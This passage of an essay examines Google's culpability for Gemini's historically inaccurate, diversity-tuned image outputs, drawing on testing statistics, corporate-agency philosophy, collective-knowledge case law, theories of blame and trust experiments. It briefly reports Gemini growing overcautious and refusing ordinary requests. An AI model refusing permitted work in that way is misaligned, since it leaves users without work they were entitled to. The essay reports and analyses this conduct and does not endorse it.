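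If three companies made the same mistake or came close to it, it was probably an easy one to make. That is evidence against calling Google's failure a gross deviation from industry standards. It is weaker evidence that those standards were good enough, since companies racing to release products may all be careless in the same way.

No direct evidence shows that Gemini's developers had read any of this. But Raghavan wrote that Google tuned the feature to avoid "traps we've seen in the past with image generation technology", so the company had evidently studied earlier failures. He listed violent pictures, sexually explicit pictures and pictures of real people, but not overcorrection, which had also been documented by then.

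### The reported warning about "overdiversification"

Solana makes the most direct claim that the Gemini team knew about the problem. People close to the project told him that the team had been warned about "overdiversification" before the launch, and that it knew its diversity system was making the results of harmless requests much worse.

Solana says the term means the erasure of white people from history, but that is his own interpretation, and his article calls Google's culture "clownish". Engineers might use the same term for too much variety in pictures of dog walkers. He doesn't say who gave the warning, when they gave it, or whether it mentioned historical requests, and he doesn't publish any document recording it.

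Other reports partly support his sources. NPR also described Google as adding hidden text to requests, and the instructions Grogan extracted from Gemini suggest the same. Sources who describe the system correctly are more likely to have been close to it. But none of this supports the claim about the warning. Brin's explanation fits badly with that claim, because a team that already knows about a fault doesn't need better testing to find it, though Brin may never have heard of the warning. The testers in the Wired account come closest to supporting the claim, but they were worried about stereotypes, which is nearly the opposite problem.

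Google hasn't clearly denied the claim in its published statements either. Raghavan's statement that the tuning "failed to account for" certain cases would be true whether or not someone had pointed those cases out. Google told Wired that no team with a role in approving or blocking a launch had recommended against launching, but it was answering a claim about Bard's original release. Even for that release, the denial doesn't rule out concerns from people without such a role, or concerns that fell short of a recommendation.

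Solana's article also contains evidence for a less sinister account. He describes thousands of people working on separate pieces of the product, rarely with each other, and says that other teams' attempts to help were "lost or ignored". Someone who ignored a message may have understood the risk perfectly well, but someone who lost it may never have understood the risk. Under the Code, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless he actually believes that it doesn't. So a manager who thought that the tuning very probably applied to historical requests, and who chose not to look, would count as knowing that it did.

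A person close to the safety system told Solana that the team spent "probably half of our engineering hours" on adding diversity. If that is even roughly right, the tuning was a major part of the team's work, which makes it harder to believe that the error came from plain inattention.

### How a test can miss the fault

Brin's admission of poor testing is the best evidence of carelessness, because a co-founder had little reason to invent it. How careless Google was depends on how easy the fault was to find.

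Suppose Google tests the feature on 500 requests, chosen at random from the requests for pictures of people that users are likely to make. If 1% of such requests trigger the fault, the chance that none of the 500 does is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, so the test will almost certainly find the fault. If only 1 request in 10,000 triggers it, the chance that the test misses it is 0.9999^500, or about 95%. Google would then need to test roughly 30,000 random requests to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. But if the public made a million such requests a day, about 100 a day would trigger the fault, which is more than enough to cause a scandal on X.

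A rare fault can therefore go undetected in good-faith testing, and the public may find it within days simply because the public is much larger than any test team. This is the strongest argument that Google's error was blameless.

The calculation assumes that testers recognise the fault when they see it. If they recognise it only one time in five, and the fault rate is 1%, the chance that a test of 500 finds nothing rises from 0.7% to about 37%. In practice the chance could be much higher, because testers tend to share instructions. If Google told all of them to check that the pictures showed a range of people, they might mark a diverse group of German soldiers as a success, and running more tests wouldn't help. Software that counted skin tones would make the same mistake every time. According to Solana, Gemini's system checked finished pictures again before showing them to users, but only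 for safety policy violations, not for accuracy.

However, testers don't have to choose requests at random. A tester who wonders where the tuning might go wrong can type ten historical requests in a few minutes. If half of all historical requests trigger the fault (another invented figure), the chance that all ten miss it is about 1 in 1,000. The statistician Nate Silver, whom Thompson quotes, argued that a request for a group such as Vikings or ice hockey players is "the base case, not an edge case". Nobody outside Google knows how common such requests are, but negligence depends on whether they were obvious ones to try, and Silver is right that they were. The Verge's staff tried a handful of historical requests, and two of them produced faulty pictures.

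OpenAI's tests for a different fault, producing pictures of public figures, show how an ordinary test can miss problems that a test aimed at known trouble finds. OpenAI ran its finished system on 500 artificial requests for public figures, and none produced a picture of one. It then ran 500 real requests from its early trial that it had already found likely to cause trouble, and about 0.7% produced a public figure. It was able to choose those requests because it had analysed more than 100,000 from the trial. Google could have chosen its historical requests with far less effort, by considering which groups of people in the past were not diverse.

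No one could fully predict a model's pictures by reading its tuning instructions. When Baum and Villasenor tested DALL-E 3 in March and April 2024, it added the word "diverse" when asked for "a group of rich people" but not when asked for "rich people". Even with the first wording, slightly fewer than half of 20 pictures showed a mix of skin tones. A developer working with a model this erratic can't be practically certain what a given request will produce. The developer is therefore unlikely to know about any particular picture in advance, which makes testing more important.

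Brin's admission doesn't by itself show whether the people who approved the launch were negligent or reckless. They were negligent if they thought the tests were adequate, and reckless if they knew that the tests were limited and that this kind of tuning tends to go wrong.

### Google's state of mind, depending on the warnings

If someone warned the team that the tuning would falsify historical pictures, and the people who approved the launch understood this, then Google was at least reckless. It may also have had knowledge in the Code's sense, because with so many users the team would have been practically certain that some would get such pictures, even if it couldn't have been certain about any single request. This doesn't hold if the team honestly believed it had fixed the problem, and the question then is how carefully it had checked. On this version of events, Raghavan's excuse is still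 literally true, because Google didn't want the pictures, but it is seriously misleading. The evidence for this version is one partisan article with anonymous sources.

If someone gave the warning but it never reached the people who approved the launch, those people were negligent rather than reckless, assuming that one team's knowledge doesn't automatically count as the company's. They didn't know about the risk, but they should have had some way of hearing about it. Whoever received the warning and failed to pass it on may have been reckless, depending on whether they understood it. Pichai's promise of "improved launch processes" fits this version well, but it would also fit almost any other failed launch.

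Even if nobody gave any warning, Google was probably still negligent about the pictures. Users had publicly complained about this kind of tuning in 2022, OpenAI had described its side effects in 2023, and a few minutes of typing historical requests would probably have exposed the fault. To establish that the error was blameless, Google would have to show that it tried such requests before the launch and that the pictures came out right. Neither Raghavan nor Brin has claimed that. The refusals are more likely to have been blameless at first, because Raghavan says the model became too cautious "over time". If that happened after the launch, no earlier test could have caught it.

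## Whose intention and knowledge count when a company tunes a model

Raghavan wrote "This wasn't what we intended" on behalf of Google, which, according to Solana, employed more than 150,000 people. Whether that statement is true, and how anyone could check it, depends on what it means for a company to intend something. It is also unclear what it means for a company to know something, since a warning to one team may or may not count as a warning to Google.

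### Three accounts of a company's intention

Some philosophers think that only individuals have intentions. In "Why Corporations Are Not Morally Responsible for Anything They Do" (1983), Manuel Velasquez argued that people are morally responsible for an act only if they formed the intention themselves and carried it out with their own bodies. A company has no mind or body, so its employees do everything we attribute to it. Jacobsen explains in a student thesis that, for Velasquez, talking about a company is just a metaphorical way of talking about a group of people. If so, Raghavan's claim was about what particular employees wanted. In three days he could hardly have asked everyone involved, though he may have meant only the few who designed and approved the tuning.

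Peter French disagreed, arguing in "The Corporation as a Moral Person" (1979) that companies have intentions of their own because they have internal decision structures. Each structure includes a chart of who may decide what, and rules for when a decision counts as the company's. French relied on Davidson's idea that one event can have several descriptions. For example, when directors raise their hands in a properly called meeting, the company may be entering into a contract. In Google's case, an engineer's private hope for fewer white people in the pictures wouldn't be Google's aim, but the aim of a guideline approved by the right managers would be, even if the engineer who implemented it disagreed.

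John Danley objected to French's account that if a company's charter and rules define which acts are its own, a company can never act illegally, because no charter authorises crimes. Google could likewise disown any inaccurate picture by pointing to an internal rule against inaccuracy. A defender of French can reply that the rules that matter are the ones a company follows in practice, even if its written rules differ. That is more plausible, but outsiders would struggle to apply the account because they don't know how Google actually approved the feature.

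*Group agency* (List and Pettit, 2011) defends a similar view with an argument about voting. Suppose three managers have to decide whether a launch is risky. They agree that it is risky if the diversity instruction applies to historical requests and many users will make such requests.

| | Does the instruction apply to historical requests? | Will many users make them? | Is the launch risky? |
|---|---|---|---|
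| Manager A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manager B | Yes | No | No |
| Manager C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

By majority vote, the managers accept both premises and reject the conclusion that follows from them. If they want the committee to be consistent, they can't adopt the majority view on every question. If they stand by their answers about the premises, the committee must treat the launch as risky, although two of the three managers think it isn't. So a group can hold a view that most of its members reject. An individualist can reply that the committee's view still comes entirely from three people following a rule. List and Pettit agree, but they think this is enough to make the group an agent.

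On a more deflationary account, talk of a company's intentions is shorthand for its policies and incentives. "Google intended variety" would mean that its guidelines, targets and promotion criteria pushed staff towards variety. Axeman, in a dissertation on French and his critics, asks whether people pass moral judgment on companies partly to get them to accept causal or legal responsibility. That would explain why we talk as if companies had minds, without requiring that they have them. *Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations* argues that treating companies as moral agents is a mistake, and that changing their behaviour might be better understood as a political goal. On the shorthand account, we learn little from Raghavan's denial. If Google rewarded staff for variety and penalised nobody for historical errors, its incentives made the errors likely,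 whether or not anyone wanted them.

All three accounts are consistent with Google having intended to produce varied images without intending to misrepresent history. The choice of account matters more for deciding what Google knew, because different people in a company can each know part of a risk.

### A launch in which nobody knows the whole risk

Imagine a company with three teams. The tuning team, thinking of requests for doctors and dog walkers, writes an instruction to vary ethnicity and gender whenever a request doesn't specify them. The research team studies what people type into the company's products and knows that many want scenes from history, but it has never seen the instruction. The launch team receives a short report that the system passed its diversity and safety tests and approves the release. No one at the company has ever thought that the system would draw Black soldiers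 in Nazi uniforms.

The company's employees knew the two facts on which the risk depended, but they may not have put them together and realised what would happen. A woman who sets her alarm for seven every day may know that tomorrow is Sunday and still not realise that she is about to wake the household. We would say that she should have realised, but not that she knew. The company seems to be in a similar position, which would make it negligent rather than reckless. But the woman needs only a moment's thought to connect the two facts, whereas nobody in the company is likely to connect them unless a manager arranges for the teams to talk, and this difference counts against the company.

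The answer changes if the managers kept the teams apart so that nobody would ask awkward questions. Their ignorance would then be culpable because they chose it. The answer also changes if both facts were in the report and the launch team didn't read it. The company would then have brought the facts together and given them to the people who needed them, so it would be odd for the launch team to use scattered information as an excuse.

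### Collective knowledge in the Bank of New England case

American courts have sometimes treated a company as knowing everything its employees collectively know. The best-known example is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), decided by the First Circuit, a federal appeals court in Boston. The law required banks to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer, James McDonough, presented two to four cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and a teller handed him a single sum of cash above the limit. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, after receiving a grand jury subpoena.

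The trial judge told the jury that if three employees each knew a different part of the reporting requirement, the bank knew all of it. The bank objected that this invited the jury to convict it for "negligently maintaining a poor communications network". The appeals court upheld the conviction, reasoning that large companies routinely divide knowledge among their employees and shouldn't escape responsibility because no single employee understood the full significance of what they collectively knew.

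The bank's objection is a good one, and it applies equally to the company with three teams. If a court adds up what different people know, it can attribute to a company knowledge that nobody had, making a careless company look like one that knowingly went ahead. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), a civil fraud case, the federal appeals court in Washington rejected a collective-knowledge jury instruction, largely out of concern that jurors could find guilty knowledge by combining facts that different employees held innocently.

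However, the judge in the bank's case didn't allow the jury to convict on pooled knowledge alone. The offence required wilfulness, so the jury also had to find that an employee had wilfully failed to file a report or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. The judge told jurors to consider how hard the bank had tried to inform its staff of the law and check that they complied. The bank was guilty because it was indifferent to the information its employees collectively held.

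The case is also weaker support for pooling than the judge's instruction suggests, because there was evidence that individual employees knew. A former teller testified that Patricia Murphy, a head teller, knew McDonough's withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to report one because he was "a good customer". The jury could therefore have convicted the bank without combining what different employees knew. Even so, Murphy and another head teller were acquitted of aiding and abetting the failures to report, while the bank was convicted on all 31 remaining counts.

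Pooling employees' knowledge is easier to defend as a way to establish what a company could have worked out than what it was thinking. The company with three teams can't say that it lacked the information, and it has to explain why nobody put it together. But failing to put it together falls short of recklessness.

### The problem of many hands

This difficulty is usually called the problem of many hands, after Dennis Thompson's "Moral Responsibility of Public Officials: The Problem of Many Hands" (1980). Thompson argued that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the results. Helen Nissenbaum's "Accountability in a Computerized Society" (1996) applied the idea to software and pointed out that the most visible cause of a failure is often far removed from the people who made the relevant decision.

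*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum et al., 2022) argues that machine learning makes it even harder to assign responsibility. Different groups choose the data, train the model, compare versions and monitor the result, and they often build on models that another company made for general use.

Solana reports that one language model used Google's pages-long diversity "preamble" to generate artificial examples, and that Google trained the prompt-rewriting model on them. If he is right, it is possible that nobody at Google wrote the words that put a Black man in a German uniform. But somebody wrote the preamble, and engineers could have compared it with the rewritten requests to see where the extra words came from. Cooper and colleagues likewise regard tracing harm through other people's models as a technical challenge that developers can meet.

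Whether developers can trace a fault depends on their records. Kroll (2020), in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, treats accountability as the ability to answer for a system, which requires records of how people built and ran it. He cites the inquiry into the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up on its first flight in 1996. Its engineers had reused guidance software from Ariane 4, but the new rocket followed a different path, which made one number too large for the software to handle. Several project partners had jointly decided which numbers to protect against this, and nobody had tested the software on the new path. The inquiry board explained the failure without singling out a culprit. Gemini's fault may have been similar, since a rule that worked for images of dog walkers failed for images of soldiers.

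### Nissenbaum on software bugs

Nissenbaum also thought that the way people talk about bugs, by which she meant errors of modelling and design as well as coding, weakens accountability. Programmers describe bugs as "inevitable" and "endemic to programming", but someone may still be to blame for a particular error even if every large program contains some. Similarly, a large city will inevitably have some fires, but someone may have started one of them by leaving a pan on the stove. If people assume that nobody could have prevented a particular error, and so nobody is to blame for it, they treat the harm as the "consequence of a glorious technology for which we hold no one accountable", and developers have less reason to look for faults.

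The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, illustrates her point. Software errors contributed to massive overdoses, some of them fatal. Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac 25* discusses the case in terms of Nissenbaum's barriers to accountability. An earlier model had a similar software fault, but its physical safety locks prevented overdoses. The manufacturer chose to leave those locks out of the Therac-25 and rely on the software instead, and it was responsible for that choice even if nobody could have avoided the programming error.

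Some faults may survive reasonable care, as Cooper and colleagues partly concede. They write that in 1996 it may have been evident that people called certain errors bugs to dodge blame, but that machine learning is statistical, and some of its errors are more plausibly inherent. They imagine a well-designed system for detecting skin cancer that its developers expect to be right 94% of the time. Out of 1,000 images, it should misclassify about 60, and a patient whose image is among them can't infer that anyone was careless. If it misclassifies 150, chance no longer plausibly explains the result. The developers may still call the extra errors a bug, although the cause could be negligence or a difference between the patients and the images used in training.

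Google gave no expected error rate for historical pictures, so nobody can make the same comparison for Gemini. But the mistakes in the disputed pictures consistently went in the direction in which Google had tuned the feature. If the model had merely been unreliable about history, users would have expected a mixture of mistakes, such as the wrong helmet or a rifle from the wrong war. The pattern points to a design decision, and leaves Google with the narrower defence that a reasonable test could have missed its effects.

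### Whether anyone at Google was to blame

None of the employees who spoke to Solana could name a person responsible for Gemini's failure, and he concluded that accountability was "impossible". Their answers are weak evidence that nobody was responsible, because people in isolated teams may not know who approved what. His conclusion is also hard to reconcile with his report that the team had been warned, since anyone who understood the warning and ignored it would be an obvious person to blame.

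Suppose, however, that Gemini's launch was like that of the company with three teams. In that company, the tuning team expected the tests to catch mistakes, the research team never saw the instruction, and the launch team trusted the report. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007) that a company can be fully fit to be held responsible even when its members aren't, because they may have excuses that the company lacks. This company can't excuse itself by saying it relied on another team, because all the teams belong to it. It also faced a significant choice about the launch and could weigh accuracy against speed, and Pettit thinks conditions of this sort make an agent fit to be held responsible.

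Pettit's conclusion is easiest to accept for answerability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, Nissenbaum treats answerability as a crucial aspect of responsibility. Cooper and colleagues note that people can be accountable because of their position, or because they can explain what happened, even if they didn't directly cause the harm. Raghavan owed the public an explanation on Google's behalf whether or not he had seen the tuning instructions.

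An individualist can accept all of this and still deny that Google itself deserves blame. They can instead blame whoever designed a launch process in which nobody compared the tuning with the requests users were likely to make, and whoever had the authority to change that process but did not. Thompson similarly rejected blaming either whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole, and wanted to judge each official by what they had contributed and what they knew or should have known. In the company with three teams, the launch team has the weakest excuse, because asking what might go wrong was part of its job. Individualists also worry that blaming "Google" lets the managers who made the decisions escape criticism, while colleagues who had no part in them share the disgrace.

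The individualist has more trouble if the launch process grew out of many small, reasonable decisions by people who have since left. The individualist may then have to say that the failure was nobody's fault, although the company might still owe compensation. Pettit can say that the company was at fault for never reviewing the process. But there is little reason to think that Gemini was such a case. Google launched the feature only about three weeks before the complaints began, so most of the people who approved it were probably still there when Raghavan wrote his post. Google could have asked them what they had known, even if Solana's sources couldn't name them.

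## Arguments that an admitted error reduces responsibility

If Google's account is true, nobody who approved the launch wanted or expected Gemini to draw Black soldiers in Nazi uniforms, and most people would think Google less blameworthy than a company that had ordered such pictures. P. F. Strawson's "Freedom and Resentment" (1962) is the best-known philosophical defence of this reaction. It ties blame to the attitudes people show towards each other as well as to the harm they cause.

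### Blame as a response to ill will

Strawson argues that if someone treads on your hand, it may hurt just as much whether he does it by accident while trying to help you or out of contempt, but you will normally resent the contempt far more. Hieronymi (2020), in *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, quotes this passage and adds a remark by Justice Holmes: "Even a dog distinguishes between being stumbled over and being kicked." She suggests that the dog may only be working out whether to fight or run, whereas people care about what they mean to the person who hurt them.

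Later philosophers developed this into quality-of-will theories of blameworthiness. Nomy Arpaly, for example, argued in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) that people deserve blame for wrong acts that come from ill will or from moral indifference. Applied to errors, the argument goes like this:

1. A person deserves blame for an act to the extent that it shows ill will towards others or disregard for them.
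2. An honest error shows neither.
3. So an honest error deserves less blame than the same act done out of ill will or disregard.

Taken literally, the premises imply that an honest error deserves no blame. To argue that the error reduces Google's responsibility, its defenders need only the weaker claim that an honest error shows less disregard than a deliberate act.

The conclusion is only a comparison with a company that intended the pictures. It also concerns blameworthiness, so Google might still owe the public an explanation or owe somebody a remedy. And it doesn't depend on the admission. If the error was honest, Google was already less to blame on 20 February, before it had said anything. The admission gives the public some evidence about Google's attitude, though from an interested party. (Whether candour earns credit of its own is a separate matter.)

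Strawson distinguished two kinds of plea that soften resentment. The first, such as "He didn't mean to", changes how we see the injury, but we still regard the person as someone who can answer for what he does. The second changes how we see the person. According to The Open University's summary of Strawson, it covers people who were temporarily not themselves and people such as children, towards whom we may take an "objective attitude" that excludes some of the usual resentment. Google's excuse is of the first kind. Raghavan's remark that sometimes "the AI just gets things wrong" invites the objective attitude towards Gemini, which is reasonable because there is little point in resenting a chatbot, but that is no reason to take the same attitude towards the company that tuned it.

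### Whether carelessness shows disregard

People can also show disregard through what they fail to notice. For example, a host is cooking for two guests, one allergic to nuts and the other to shellfish. She checks every label for nuts but makes the soup with prawn stock. She didn't mean to make anyone ill, but the guest with the shellfish allergy may still resent her mistake, because she was careful about the other guest's safety and not his.

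Google's critics can make a similar complaint. Solana says the team worked hard on diversity, but neither he nor Raghavan describes a comparable effort to get history right or to notice whom the pictures left out. If a company's attitudes consist in what it prioritizes in its guidelines and tests, this uneven effort is evidence that Google cared less about accuracy than about avoiding offence from too little variety.

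But suppose the guest with the nut allergy had collapsed at the host's last party. The host's attention is still uneven, but it no longer suggests that she cares less about the other guest, because she is guarding against what went wrong before. Google can make the same argument, since the failures it knew best were stereotypes. A team can concentrate on the failures it has seen without despising the people harmed by a different one.

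This reply explains why Google addressed stereotypes first, but is less convincing about why it didn't go further. By the launch, overcorrection was also a documented failure and easy to test for. Neglecting accuracy therefore suggests some disregard, though mild. Google presumably preferred accurate history to false history but didn't care enough to check.

The reply is weaker for ordinary pictures in which Gemini left out white people. Solana's sources claim, without proof so far, that the team noticed how rarely white people appeared and accepted it. If that is true, the omission wasn't an error, and the quality-of-will argument doesn't reduce Google's responsibility for those pictures, though it would still apply to the pictures of soldiers.

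How much blame Google deserves may also depend on how hard it was to do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* summarises Gunnar Björnsson's view that an ancient slaveholder is less blameworthy than a contemporary one because the ancient slaveholder's society made it harder to show proper moral concern. Former Google employees complained of a culture in which people found it hard to question diversity measures. If they are right, then by the same reasoning individual engineers who kept quiet deserve less blame, and the managers who created or tolerated that culture deserve more. The difficulty hardly excuses the company itself, because the company created it.

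### Tracing ignorance back to an earlier choice

An honest error usually involves ignorance, but ignorance doesn't always excuse. Philosophers call ignorance culpable when the person is to blame for it. In "Culpable Ignorance" (1983), Holly Smith discussed a doctor who damages a premature baby's eyes by giving it too much oxygen. He doesn't know the danger, but he would have if he had read a recent issue of his medical journal. Smith called an earlier failure like not reading the journal a "benighting act", because it leaves the person ignorant when he later does harm.

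In Gemini's case, the benighting act (the earlier act that caused the ignorance) was probably choosing test requests that didn't expose the fault. Google then launched the feature without knowing how it would depict the past.

It is unclear whether Smith's doctor is to blame for the baby's injury or only for failing to read his medical journal. Another doctor might skip the same issue of the journal but never treat a premature baby. If the two doctors are equally to blame, the injury adds nothing to the first doctor's blame. By the same reasoning, a developer who skipped the historical tests, but whose users never asked for historical pictures, would be as blameworthy as Google. Google would then be to blame for testing too little, but not also for the scandal that followed.

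Michael Zimmerman's "Moral Responsibility and Ignorance" (1997) and Gideon Rosen's "Skepticism about Moral Responsibility" (2004) reach a more radical conclusion. FitzPatrick (2008), in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, sets out Rosen's argument in ten steps, which can be shortened to these:

1. People are responsible for a wrong act either directly, as a bank robber is for shooting a teller, or because they are responsible for something earlier that led to it.
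2. Someone who doesn't know that the reasons weigh against an act isn't directly responsible for it.
3. So someone who acts from ignorance is to blame only if he is to blame for whatever left him ignorant.
4. He is to blame for that only if he knew at the time that he ought to find out more, or if he was to blame for not knowing even that.
5. So all blame for wrong acts begins with somebody knowingly acting against his own better judgement.

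Philosophers call acting against one's better judgement akrasia. Zimmerman concluded that people are to blame less often than we think. Rosen added that we can never be confident that akrasia occurred in a particular case, so we should suspend judgement about blame. Akrasia is hard to identify partly because people can convince themselves that a wrong act is right. FitzPatrick mentions Eric Poehlman, a scientist who told a court that falsifying data had come to seem right to him because the people in his lab depended on grants for their salaries. If that was true, Poehlman wasn't acting against his judgement when he falsified the data. Akrasia is also hard to identify because a person may know better but fail to bring the knowledge to mind.

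To apply the argument to Gemini, we trace the picture of the soldier back to the launch, then to the tests, and then to whoever left history out of them. If that person never thought about history, we have to look further back, perhaps to a manager who set a tight deadline, and we may never reach anyone who did what they believed to be wrong. The most promising place to look for such a person is the launch decision, which Google reportedly made despite objections from employees who had tested the feature. But the managers who made it may have sincerely believed it was right, given the competition from OpenAI. So Rosen would tell us to suspend judgement about them even if we were certain the employees had objected.

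However, managers can't escape responsibility simply by saying they weren't sure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* notes a plausible argument that lacking knowledge doesn't excuse someone who still believes he is acting wrongly. By this argument, a manager who believed the tests were inadequate but couldn't have proved it would not be excused.

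Manuel Vargas objects to tracing blame back in this way because the person often lacked the necessary knowledge at the earlier time too. Whoever first wrote Google's instruction to vary people's ethnicity presumably wasn't thinking about the German army. In *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, Timpe (2018) replies that the problem shrinks once we consider more carefully what knowledge responsibility requires. In Gemini's case, much depends on how specific the foresight has to be. A person could realise that adding words to a request can change its meaning, as OpenAI had warned, without imagining a soldier in 1943.

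Matt King, in *Tracing the Epistemic Condition*, considers whether philosophers could do without tracing by treating such cases as recklessness or negligence. This approach suits Gemini well because we can judge the launch by what the people who approved it knew, or should have known, at the time, without having to find one bad decision months earlier that accounts for all the blame.

### Blame without a knowing wrong

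FitzPatrick thinks Rosen exaggerates how hard it is to detect akrasia, or acting against one's own judgement. His example is eating a heaping bowl of ice cream while knowing perfectly well that, with his cholesterol, he shouldn't. Guilt felt at the time is often good evidence of akrasia, although people can also feel guilty out of habit or because every option seems wrong.

A company's written records can show what its staff thought better than guilt can. A launch report listing untested requests, or an email calling the tests inadequate, could show that somebody had doubts and went ahead anyway. Outsiders don't know what Google's managers thought largely because they haven't seen such records.

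FitzPatrick also argues that ignorance can be culpable without akrasia. On his account, culpability depends on what the person was capable of, what opportunities society gave him to learn better, and whether he neglected his duty to find out by voluntarily exercising a vice. Google had the capability, since it employed many experts and had already built evaluation teams. It also had the opportunity, since users and OpenAI had publicly described the side effects of diversity tuning. A vice is harder to establish. The poor testing that Brin admitted could reflect overconfidence or a lack of curiosity, which would count as vices, but it could also reflect a reasonable decision about how to use limited testing time.

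George Sher's *Who Knew?* (2009) rejects the "searchlight view" that people are responsible only for what they are aware of doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* illustrates the ordinary awareness requirement with John, who presses a button that starts a treadmill while Mary is on it. Under this requirement, John is directly to blame only if he is aware that he is starting the treadmill with Mary on it. Many philosophers deny that direct responsibility requires such awareness, according to the entry.

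Sher gives the example of a mother who leaves the family dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school. She gets caught up in a dispute inside and forgets the dog. She never decides to do anything she thinks is wrong, but most people would hold her responsible. Sher explains that she should have realised what she was doing, given what she knew, and that her failure to realise it came from the attitudes and traits that make her the person she is.

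By this test, Google is responsible if it overlooked history because of the same priorities that shaped the rest of the product. A single lost message would be a weaker basis for blame, unless losing messages was typical of how Google worked, as Solana's description of its isolated teams suggests. Sher's account may assign responsibility too widely, since almost any lapse comes from some feature of the person, and a poor memory doesn't necessarily show a lack of concern for others. The quality-of-will argument handles this better because it bases blame on whether the oversight reflects what the person cares about.

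Rosen argues that blame always requires somebody to act against their better judgement. If so, a company can avoid blame by employing people who never consider what might go wrong. FitzPatrick's account avoids this problem and is the most plausible of those considered here. On this account, Google's ignorance makes it less blameworthy than a company that intended the pictures, but Google still deserves some blame for them if overconfidence or lack of curiosity caused the ignorance.

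### Experiments on apologies and trust

Psychologists have tested whether people treat incompetence more leniently than dishonesty. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, showed 200 business students a video of an interview with a job applicant at an accounting firm. Her former employer's staff had accused her of filing a tax return that understated a client's income. Some participants heard that she had done it because she didn't know the tax rules well enough, and others that she had done it intentionally. She then either took responsibility, apologised and promised that it wouldn't happen again, or denied the accusation and blamed office politics. The researchers assigned participants to these versions at random. Their average ratings, on scales from 1 to 7, were as follows:

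| Accusation | Response | Perceived integrity | Willingness to hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't know the rules | Apology | 5.32 | 4.56 |
| Didn't know the rules | Denial | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| Did it intentionally | Apology | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Did it intentionally | Denial | 4.39 | 4.45 |

The apology worked better than the denial when the applicant was accused of incompetence, but worse when the accusation was dishonesty. The researchers' explanation is that people accept that a competent person can sometimes perform badly, but assume that an honest person never cheats. The choice of response made no significant difference of this kind to perceived competence or to willingness to take risks with the applicant.

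In a second experiment, 444 students also learned whether an official investigation had found her guilty. If she was guilty of an error caused by ignorance, they rated her integrity at 4.60 when she had apologised and 2.62 when she had denied it. If she was guilty of doing it intentionally, the ratings were 2.63 and 2.72, so lying barely affected her perceived integrity. It did reduce the students' willingness to hire her, from 4.07 to 2.82.

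In its statement, Google apologised for a blunder and denied having intended the pictures, combining the two responses that worked best in the first experiment. A dishonest company that wanted to regain trust would say the same thing as an honest one, so even if the statement reassured people, that wouldn't be evidence that it was true.

The comparison is inexact because in the experiments the accuser decided whether the fault was incompetence or dishonesty, whereas with Gemini this was the main dispute. Rhodes, Clarke and Yamaguchi (2025) class performance failures as violations of competence and "community insensitivity" as a violation of integrity. A picture of a Black man in a Nazi uniform could be either. The participants in the experiments were also students judging one applicant, rather than users judging a company.

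Fuoli and colleagues report that experiments on trust between individuals have consistently found the same pattern, but that an experiment on organisations had more mixed results. In *Communication after an integrity-based trust violation* (2017), 368 participants judged an organisation's response to an integrity violation. An apology helped restore trust because participants found it more credible than an excuse or a refusal, but it also damaged trust because it made the organisation seem more responsible. An apology therefore isn't always the worse choice for an organisation accused of dishonesty.

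### Experiments on outrage at algorithms

*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) tested more directly whether anger depends on perceived motive. Its eight studies mostly concerned a technology company that hired almost no women because either an algorithm or a human specialist had given female applicants low ratings. In the main comparison, with 770 participants, outrage averaged 61.10 out of 100 when an algorithm was responsible and 73.40 when a human was. Participants also thought the algorithm was less motivated by prejudice, which statistically accounted for the difference in outrage. An initial sample of 240 hadn't shown a significant difference, so the researchers registered a plan for a larger sample and continued.

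Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies, the gap between outrage at the human and outrage at the algorithm was larger for those who said they knew more about AI.

In the study closest to the dispute over Gemini, all 783 participants read about the same discrimination by an algorithm, but what they were told about its programmers varied. On a seven-point scale, outrage averaged 5.83 when the programmers worked for a company known for treating women badly, 5.52 when participants had no information about them, and 4.96 when they worked for a company founded by women and known for equal pay. The researchers acknowledge that some of this may be a general dislike of the sexist company spreading to everything it makes. But the result suggests that it mattered to Google's critics to show that its staff were biased because people judge the same picture more harshly if they think its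 makers wanted it.

These findings support the first premise of the quality-of-will argument as a description of how people react. They are less informative about admitted errors, because none of the eight studies included a company that explained or apologised for its mistake. The studies also compared an algorithm with a human, rather than accidental tuning with deliberate tuning. The basic finding may not be consistent across studies either. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four studies with 1,252 participants in which people thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing.

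### Why less anger doesn't show less responsibility

Even if experiments showed that admitting an error always calms the public, this wouldn't show that the developer was less responsible, because public anger depends on many things that don't affect what the developer did. If Elon Musk had ignored the Gemini pictures, for example, fewer people would have been angry, but Google's testing before the launch would have been just as poor.

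Even if Strawson's theory ties responsibility to people's reactions, less resentment doesn't simply mean less responsibility, because his account of excuses assumes that resentment can be mistaken. If you learn that the man who trod on your hand was pushed, you have a reason to stop resenting him, and if you then learn that nobody pushed him, that reason disappears. Responsibility depends on the attitude a person actually showed, which the public can judge too harshly or too leniently.

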